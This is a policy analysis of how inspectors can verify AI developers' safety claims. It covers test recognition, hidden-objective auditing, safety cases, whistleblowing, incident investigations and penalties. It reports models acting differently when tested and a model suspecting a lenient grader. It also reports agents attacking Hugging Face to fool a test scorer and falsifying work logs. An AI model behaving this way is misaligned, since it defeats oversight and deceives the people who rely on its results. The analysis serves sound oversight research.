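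Models can recognise tests more often than they mention them. AISI found that Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test 9.8% of the time in one evaluation and 2.8% in another, and attributed these low rates mainly to its efforts to make the tests realistic. But when AISI asked the model to tell real sessions from imitations, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. AISI concluded that it could not be confident the model would behave as well in real use as it did in the evaluation.

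An inspector who counted only the times a model said it suspected a test would miss much of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity alone in 6.5% of test turns, while the model voiced it in 1.1%. The voiced rate also varies between models. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more than earlier models. A month later it reported that Opus 5 voiced less, and it could not explain why.

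A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested, then repeated its behavioural tests. Some misconduct rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, but most other results barely changed. Anthropic suggested an innocent explanation: the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would ask in real use too. But the suppression seems to have reduced spoken awareness much more than unspoken awareness, so the experiment may understate how much awareness affects behaviour.

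Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it recognises that it is in a simulation where nothing has real consequences. A test result can therefore understate or overstate bad behaviour, and a developer could be punished for conduct that would never occur in use.

Suppose, using the same invented figures, that models whose safety claims are false recognise the test and behave well in four-fifths of the cases the inspection would otherwise have caught. The inspection then catches 12% of false claims instead of 60%. A clean result lowers the chance that a claim is false only from 20% to about 19%, so the developer has paid for an inspection that gives the public almost no information.

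An AI model can learn to recognise tests as a side effect of training. An honest developer may then pass on misleading results without knowing it, which a fine for lying would not deter. In this respect, an AI inspector has a harder problem than the officials who investigated Volkswagen. Engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests in its cars, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible.

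### The argument that testing cannot prove absence

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws rely on tests for claims that tests cannot support.

Seth and Sankarapu start from the premise that AI rules increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control, and has limited capacity for catastrophe. They examined 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks, 17 of them new rules issued since 2019 across 13 jurisdictions. Few of these texts ask for proof that hidden aims are absent, which weakens the premise. Seth and Sankarapu mostly infer the demand from broader duties to assess catastrophic risk, and they checked only 4 of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They also misread California's SB 53, saying that lawmakers dropped civil penalties from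 it when the act allows them. But developers make such safety claims whether or not a law requires them. Anthropic, for example, claims that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely".

The next premise is that outside evaluators mostly see only a model's outputs and its documents. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a rule assumes and the access inspectors have. They published in May 2026, before the EU's inspection powers took effect. Those powers narrow the gap in law but not in practice, because the Commission has not yet used them on a model.

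The central premise is that a model that hides an objective whenever it is under test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective, so no amount of testing can tell them apart. This is correct if the hiding is perfect. In terms of the table, the inspection would then flag false claims no more often than true ones, and a clean result would leave the 20% unchanged. If the hiding sometimes fails, testing still provides evidence, and its value depends on how often the hiding fails. Someone therefore has to measure how often behavioural tests catch hidden aims before anyone relies on them.

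Seth and Sankarapu add a premise about incentives. Companies want to release quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and everyone prefers tests that are easy to run. Once one law allows such tests as proof, lawmakers are likely to copy it in later ones. Seth and Sankarapu present this plausible premise as a reason to expect the gap to last rather than as a proven cause. The rest of the argument does not depend on it, because people's reasons for using a test do not affect what the test can prove.

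The final premise is that research on models' inner workings is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. Seth and Sankarapu therefore conclude that tests are often good enough to assess bias, to assess robustness within stated limits, or to show that a capability is present. They argue that laws should separate those claims from claims that something hidden is absent, and should limit how much weight test results carry for claims of absence. They also propose a voluntary pilot in which outside evaluators would check three kinds of evidence from inside the model.

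One kind of evidence comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a concept in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Another comes from activation patching, which replaces some of those numbers with ones from a different input to see whether the behaviour changes. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training, to check that the relevant structure appeared during it. The evaluator would reproduce all three on secure hardware, with a fixed computing budget and thresholds set beforehand, and would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. Requiring three kinds makes the check harder to game, because a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe without changing how it behaves.

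However, the pilot would not test the claims that motivate the paper, such as "This model has no hidden objective". It accepts only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that full patching on models above 405 billion is not yet practical on secure hardware.

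### What evidence from inside a model adds

Access to a model's internals can reveal things that its answers do not show. Anthropic used a tool that turns Opus 5's activations into short English descriptions on a task in which the model was checking expenses. Two policy rules covered the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model planned to include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's readings at that moment included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the task never mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap.

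An inspector who read only the report would have found an error, and the internal reading suggests why it occurred. But Anthropic ran the tool mostly on an early version of the model, and on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so the findings don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The tool's descriptions can also be ambiguous. When the model wrote notes for its own later sessions, the tool repeatedly produced the phrase "self-preservation". Anthropic did not consider this concerning, because it took the phrase to describe the notes rather than a wish to survive. A more suspicious inspector could interpret the phrase differently, and there is no settled test for either interpretation.

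Researchers can check such methods more directly by deliberately hiding something in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind contest in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with tools for looking inside the model did much better than a team without access to the training data. This supports their case for deeper access, but by their description the teams differed in both tools and data, so the contest cannot show how much of the advantage came from looking inside the model.

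A larger experiment compared the tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

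Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI model write varied prompts for the target, without any access to the target's internals. On the easiest group of models, tools that analyse internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made little difference on other groups. One tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use.

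These results count against part of Seth and Sankarapu's remedy. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if, among other findings, their three kinds of internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing good models from well-disguised bad ones. *AuditBench* provides some evidence of this, though it tested somewhat different tools and a fairly small investigator model. It does not show that behavioural tests are good enough either, since even the best tool missed 42% of planted behaviours with ten guesses per attempt.

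It would be a mistake to put the best success rate straight into the table, even though it is close to the invented 60%. Every model in the experiment was hiding something, so the success rates do not measure how often an investigator would accuse a model that was hiding nothing. The rates also varied widely between behaviours. Using conversation alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. An inspector who doesn't know what kind of aim a model might be hiding cannot know which rate applies. Models trained more strongly against confessing were harder to audit, and a frontier model with a real hidden aim might conceal it better than any of them.

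Probes for deception have produced much better figures. In experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if deception is rare, most alarms would still be false. Suppose a model gives a million answers, ten of them deceptive. The probe would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. The probe would be useful for choosing which answers to read closely, but a single alarm would be very poor grounds for a penalty. The researchers also staged the deception in these experiments, and a model might deceive in ways that produce different internal signals.

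### The case for judging the use instead of the model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that evidence from inside a model is valuable but object to making it the test for whether people may use the model. They cite a medical study in which a model's answers left out many of the hazards that researchers could detect in its activations. The share detectable in the activations was 53 percentage points higher than the share reflected in the answers.

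This finding matters less for an inspector than for a doctor, who needs the model to give the right answer. An inspector checking for concealment is looking for information that the model has but does not report. The finding is still relevant to inspectors, because a dangerous idea in a model's activations does not show that the model will act on it. Grading a developer on such readings alone could punish it for something its model represents but would never do.

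Konrad and colleagues compare models to surgeons. A hospital does not need a theory of a surgeon's brain, because it relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They would authorise each use of a model in a similar way, and only if it met six conditions:

- the authorisation covers a defined area of use
- someone independent can check the outputs
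- somebody monitors performance after release
- a named party is responsible
- people affected can appeal
- an authority can withdraw permission, under triggers set in advance

A use that fails any one of these conditions would not get permission, however well it does on the rest. This rule resembles the refusal to average grades, and it would expose weaknesses. In American medicine, most of the other conditions are fairly well met, but a review found that the documents for only 62 of 692 approved AI devices included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

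The comparison with surgeons is persuasive for a model that reads scans, since errors appear one patient at a time and the hospital can learn from them. It works less well for hidden aims. Surgeons have a long record as a profession, and no single surgeon operates in millions of places at once. A hidden aim would be present in every use of the model, including uses that separate authorities had each approved. Withdrawing permission after a first disaster would protect people only from later ones. The proposal also concentrates on deployments in areas such as health care, credit and criminal justice, where people outside the developer use the model or are affected by it. When a developer deploys a model internally, there is no patient or borrower who could appeal.

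Konrad and colleagues largely concede this when they answer the objection that only internal inspection can detect deceptive aims. They accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct signal, and deny only that it is enough by itself. Their position on hidden aims is therefore closer to Seth and Sankarapu's than their paper's title suggests. Neither paper offers a method that an inspector could use today to certify that a frontier model has no hidden aims.

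### Measuring how good the inspectors are

A regulator could at least replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones. Specialists could plant hidden behaviours in some copies of a developer's model, leave other copies alone, and give inspectors the mixture unlabelled. This would measure how often the inspectors catch a planted problem and how often they raise a false alarm on an untouched copy. *AuditBench* already does the part with planted behaviours, using smaller models. The inspector's report could then state the catch rate alongside the grade, and a clean result from a team that finds 20% of planted problems would get a lower assurance level than one from a team that finds 80%.

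The exercise would require somebody to retrain copies of a frontier model to misbehave and then guard them, because a stolen copy could be more dangerous than the original. The specialists would also have to vary how they plant behaviours, because the method affects how easy a behaviour is to find. The best tool in *AuditBench* found up to 87% of behaviours when researchers had planted them through written descriptions, but it lost most of its advantage on models that had learned them from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

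The limit on what testing can show about rare failures also applies to tests of inspectors. If a team found all 20 planted behaviours, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 14%, and that bound would apply only to behaviours like the planted ones. Such exercises cannot measure the remaining number in the table, the chance that the claim was false before anyone tested it. To judge that, an inspector has to look at how the developer built the model and how reliable its earlier claims have been.

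## Judging a product from the process, the records and the people behind it

Inspectors of injectable medicines already judge most vials by how the manufacturer made them. To test whether a vial is sterile, a laboratory has to open it and try to grow bacteria from the contents, so a tested vial cannot be sold. A manufacturer typically tests about 20 vials from a large batch. If 1% of the vials contained bacteria, all 20 would still pass about 82% of the time.

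### From the steriliser to the vial

Inspectors therefore rely on measurements of how quickly heat kills bacteria. At a fixed temperature, the number of survivors falls by nine-tenths every D minutes, and laboratories have measured D for the most heat-resistant kinds. A vial that starts with N₀ bacteria has an average of N₀ × 10^(−t/D) left after t minutes. With 100 bacteria and a D of one minute, eight minutes of heating leaves about one survivor per million vials, which is the usual standard for sterility.

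The manufacturer must first show that its own steriliser achieves this. It puts temperature sensors and heat-resistant spores in the places that heat up most slowly, runs the machine several times and confirms that the spores die. Drug regulators call this validation. From then on, the inspector mainly checks that every batch received the same treatment. Some regulators let manufacturers sell heat-sterilised products based on these records, without testing the finished batch for sterility.

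Records help only if people believe them. In 1972, several patients died at a hospital in Plymouth, England, after receiving contaminated glucose drips. An official inquiry found that trapped air had kept the lower part of the manufacturer's steriliser too cool. A temperature recorder had shown the fault, but staff assumed the recorder was broken, and the bottles they sent for testing passed.

Judging a product this way is valid only if we know how the process affects the result. AI developers record their training runs in great detail, but they have no equivalent of the formula for heat sterilisation that would predict a model's aims from its training data and rewards. Anthropic, for example, could not explain why Opus 5 voiced less suspicion of tests than Sonnet 5. A steriliser is most likely to fail in its coolest corner, but nobody knows which situations are most likely to make a model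 fail.

Developers also keep changing the process. A drug manufacturer that changes how it loads its steriliser has to validate the process again, while a frontier developer changes the data, the methods and often the model's size for each major release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

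Some safeguards meet the condition. If a company's computers block any copying of model weights until two people approve it, a dishonest employee cannot copy them alone, and an inspector can confirm this by examining the control and trying to bypass it.

Evidence about a model's training is better at raising doubts about its disposition than at settling them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now advises developers not to reward a model for completing a task by cheating. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model may then learn to disguise it. An inspector who found either practice would have good reason to trust the model less. If the inspector found neither, the model could still have picked up bad aims in a way nobody has thought of.

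### Rules about how a company manages risk

Governments often regulate processes that nobody has validated to the standard of a steriliser. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) describe management-based rules, which make a company study its own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan. They contrast these with rules that prescribe equipment or set a required result. They argue that management-based rules make most sense when companies differ too much for one prescribed solution and officials cannot easily measure the result. Food manufacturers, for example, have to identify and monitor the points where contamination could enter their products.

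Frontier AI fits this description well, which helps explain why California and Illinois let each developer write its own safety framework. Some evidence suggests that the approach can work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 American factories, some of them in states that required factories to plan how to reduce pollution. Factories under the planning rules cut their releases of toxic chemicals more than the others did, and the effect lasted for about six years. But a factory that uses less of a chemical also saves money by buying less of it. An AI developer has less reason to look hard for risks, because finding one may mean delaying a release.

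These systems fail mainly when a company's paperwork is good but its practice is poor. In 2008, a private auditor rated a peanut-processing plant in Georgia "superior". Within a year, salmonella in the company's products had made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company had shipped products with false laboratory certificates, and a judge later sentenced its former chief executive to 28 years in prison.

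An inspector is more likely to notice this by starting from events than from forms. Suppose a developer promises that someone will review every serious alert about an AI agent within 30 minutes. An inspector who asks for review forms will get completed ones. It is better to draw 50 alerts at random from the monitoring system and ask what happened after each. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. An inspector could trigger a harmless alert at three in the morning and see whether the run stops.

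Even a company that follows its procedures perfectly may have chosen the wrong ones. Checks on management can show that a developer ran its test for biological weapons risks before every release, as promised, but not that the test was any good.

### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to supply the missing link. In it, the company makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its modern form owes much to Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation. Since the 1990s, British law has barred operators from running an installation until the safety regulator accepts its safety case. The operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risk as far as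 is reasonably practicable. British nuclear operators work under a similar requirement.

The requirement puts the burden on the company, which knows the system best, but a company can write a safety case to justify a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for it the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case left more than 40% of the listed hazards open and missed the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the design flaw and prevented the disaster.

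He also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, too obscure and too often written by outside consultants who never spoke to the people using the equipment. The criticism of length matters for AI because Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases in 2024, expected that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Most readers could miss the weakest assumption in a document that long.

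*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies lessons from the older industries to claims about deceptive models and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On September 28, 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI wants the documentation to eventually become a full safety case and calls this an "aspirational north star".

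Several of the details address the Nimrod problem. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone on another team must look for holes in the case, estimate the risk separately and write a dissent, to which the training team must respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. Auditors should get enough access to check the case.

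However, the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, whereas a North Sea operator has to persuade a public regulator. The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines also cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. No regulator can refuse the run because OpenAI skipped one of these steps.

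### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a developer claims that if it uses a new model internally for three months, the model is very unlikely to cause serious harm by covertly working against the company. OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders examine several parts of such an argument. On November 16, it signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, will put a team of six inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), lists the four claims Apollo will assess. These are the first four steps of the sketch below, and the last two are added because a complete case would need them.

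| Step in the argument | What an inspector can check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A random sample of training tasks and graders, to see whether cheating paid | Whether sound rewards lead to sound aims |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | The transcripts and a repeat of the tests, with new ones added | Whether the tests were hard enough and the model recognised them |
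| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | The complete logs | Whether a search would recognise an attempt |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | The share of planted examples that they catch | Whether real subversion would look like the planted examples |
| An alert would stop the model in time | A surprise drill | How fast the model could do serious harm |
| The case covers every likely route to harm | Whether each listed route has its own argument and evidence | Whether the list is complete |

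The inspector can do useful work on every step, but each requires some judgement. The steps also depend on one another. If monitors cannot detect subversive reasoning, the clean logs in the third step are much weaker evidence, because an attempt at subversion may have gone unnoticed.

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its model would not try to subvert it and 90% confident of stopping any attempt. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But a model that recognises tests and disguises its reasoning could make both wrong. In the worst case they always fail together, and the chance is 10%. A safety case should therefore identify which of its steps share a weakness, and an inspector should reject one that multiplies small probabilities without doing so.

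Nobody can prove the last step, but a developer can make its assumptions visible. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman describes a case that considered nine pathways to harm and argued, in a couple of pages for each, that the risk was low. An inspector can look for pathways the case missed. The Nimrod's engineers also had a list of hazards, which made the safety case look thorough.

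### Staff who speak up

A developer writes its own safety case and keeps most of the records behind it. Its employees may know about problems that appear in neither. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra precautions followed.

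The reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than someone's memory of a conversation. OpenAI now says it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, a change that suggests the warning had merit. An inspector who had received those emails in the spring could have asked for the monitoring records before anything went wrong. But the emails alone would not have proved that monitoring was inadequate. Employees see only part of a company, and some are mistaken or have a grievance, so an inspector should treat a warning as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding.

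Employees will speak only if they expect to keep their jobs. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that former colleagues are now afraid to work with outside experts in ways the company used to encourage.

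OpenAI disputes this. It says that it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns (statement reprinted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as a warning against self-regulation. Whoever is right, the dismissals damage inspection, because staff who are unsure what they may tell an outsider will probably say less.

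California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators such as METR. Any law that relies on private inspectors should protect reports to them too, because employees could otherwise lose protection by giving inspectors the information they need.

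Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing a finding based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the finding or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company keep an engineer's specific doubt out of the published report.

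### Incident reports

A developer usually writes its own incident reports too, but it does not control whether an incident leaves evidence elsewhere. Victims have their own logs, and outside security researchers may notice a flaw first. Independent researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded them.

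What a developer must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law defines involve injury, death or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, met none of these definitions. An inspector learns less from a year without reports when the definition is narrow.

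METR wants companies to systematically record cases in which their agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These records would include near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

A long log may mean that a company's models behave badly or that its monitors work well. Frenkel and colleagues write that OpenAI's models have been involved in the largest known number of worrying incidents, but that count leaves out any incidents nobody has discovered. An inspector can estimate how many incidents a log misses by comparing it with those that outsiders found. Suppose a developer has logged 12 incidents, outsiders have found 5, and 3 of those 5 also appear in the log. The log then seems to catch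 about 60% of incidents, which suggests a true total of about 20. The real number is probably higher, because outsiders tend to notice conspicuous incidents, which the developer is also more likely to catch.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's study of the Hugging Face attack shows what an outside investigation can achieve when the company agrees to cooperate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days between July 29 and August 16, 2026. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to fill gaps in it. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26.

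The investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers.

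The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. When OpenAI first disclosed the attack, The Decoder reported that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The investigators concluded that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Many agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

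The data came from OpenAI, so the investigators had to check how complete it was. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the agents' records for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the records captured a little over 90% of the activity. An inspector can use this method whenever two sets of records describe the same events. Hugging Face's own account of when it cut the agents off also matched the investigators' data, which gave them a check from outside OpenAI.

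Some of the records were also unreliable. Agents had deliberately falsified parts of about 7% of the work records, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. Agents could also have altered the messages, because OpenAI copied them after agents had gained enough control of its systems to do so. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommended storing agents' records so that nobody can change them.

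Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators say they could not rule out deliberate deception, but that the work would have been impossible in the time without AI help. An inspection agency could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, at least to repeat a sample of the analysis.

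METR took no payment from OpenAI but received roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, or about $67,000 for each day on site. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR says that, apart from these quotations and any omissions noted in the text, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its wording and redactions.

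OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about events between June 26 and July 13. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. They also omitted the three things an inspector assessing a claim about disposition would most want to know: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

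OpenAI says in its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis and that it hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so it has not endorsed the whole account.

On the online forum LessWrong, readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* praised the researchers but objected to the terms. One argued that no other industry would call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the results and refuse access next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB investigates American air crashes under its own legal powers. It lets manufacturers contribute expertise, but it decides the scope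 and writes the conclusions. It also cannot fine anyone, which makes it easier for companies and crews to cooperate. The objection is fair about scope, though METR's findings were embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI did not dictate them. An AI law could give investigators the same powers and require an investigation whenever an incident reached a set severity.

### Which claims each method supports

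Indirect evidence helps more with some of the five kinds of claim than with others. Most of these methods are better at exposing a false claim than at confirming a true one.

| Method | Claims it can support | Claims it can count against |
|---|---|---|
| Validated process | Safeguards that work by a known mechanism | Disposition, if training rewarded cheating |
| Checks on management | Conduct; procedures for internal deployment | Conduct and internal deployment, if practice differs from paperwork |
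| Safety case | All five, with no more confidence than its evidence and assumptions allow | All five, if a necessary step fails |
| Whistleblowers | Few, because silence has many causes | Conduct, safeguards and internal deployment; the others if staff saw undisclosed test results |
| Incident reports | Safeguards and internal deployment, if the log is nearly complete | Capability, safeguards, disposition and internal deployment |
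| Investigation after an incident | Conduct, within the agreed scope | All five |

Capability appears in the right-hand column because an agent that breaks into another company's systems has shown that it can. Claims about disposition are the hardest to support. If there have been no incidents or employee complaints, the model may have good aims, or it may have bad ones that it has not yet had a reason to reveal.

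Indirect evidence can also help estimate the share of a developer's claims that were false before anyone checked, a figure no test supplies. An inspector could list every safety claim a developer makes and mark the ones that later prove false. If 6 of 40 past claims had failed, 15% would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next claim of the same kind is false. The true share could be higher, since some false claims may never come to light. A record built mostly on claims about conduct would also be a poor guide to claims about a model's aims.

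## How penalties are set in current laws and bills

Some current AI laws and bills set a maximum penalty for each violation, others set a maximum for each day, and others base the penalty on a share of the company's turnover. For the same month-long violation by a large developer, these three formulas give penalties ranging from $1 million to $600 million, and some bills set no maximum.

### A maximum for each violation

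California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with the amount "dependent upon the severity of the violation" (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow their own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers are also barred from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but they face no penalty under this clause if they do. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

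The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that lawmakers made to the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing cost $500 million, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

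Illinois and New York raise the maximum for repeat offenders. Under the Illinois act, a developer faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, as the National Law Review reports. Violations include failing to obtain the yearly audit. A developer that operates without registering, or files false information when it registers, pays a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

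New York's RAISE Act has the same two maximums. The state legislature had passed a version that set them at $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for much lower penalties before signing the act, according to the New York Law Journal (2025).

A maximum penalty per violation does not limit the total. A California developer that failed to publish ten required documents might owe $10 million. The California clause also does not say whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or 30, and the attorney general and the developer would have reason to disagree about the number.

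### A maximum for each day

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the federal FRONTIER Act, a developer would owe up to $1 million per violation, and "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation". Days count from the start of the violation, even if it is discovered later. If a developer had promised in its framework to secure its model weights, and an inspector found that they had been open to copying for 200 days, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, compared with perhaps $1 million under SB 53.

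The bill's main penalties punish a developer more clearly for obstructing the inspection than for failing it. A very large developer can owe a fine if it does not hire an IVO, denies the IVO access, misses the deadline for replying to the IVO's findings, or misrepresents the facts in the follow-up report it must send to the Under Secretary of Commerce. Poor safeguards are not on the list, so if an IVO reported that a developer's protections were inadequate, the developer could reply on time that it planned only minor changes and owe nothing under that clause. It would still be liable if the weakness violated its own safety framework or if the framework failed to meet the minimum federal requirements.

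Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model if the danger were imminent. A developer that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The bill does much less about a safeguard that is poor but poses no imminent danger, which is what an inspector is more likely to find.

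At the end of October 2026, New York lawmakers proposed the RAISE Act 2.0, which would set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS. It would require yearly outside audits, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) adds that the state would license the examiners and that the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. The bill expires when the legislature's two-year session ends at the end of December, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

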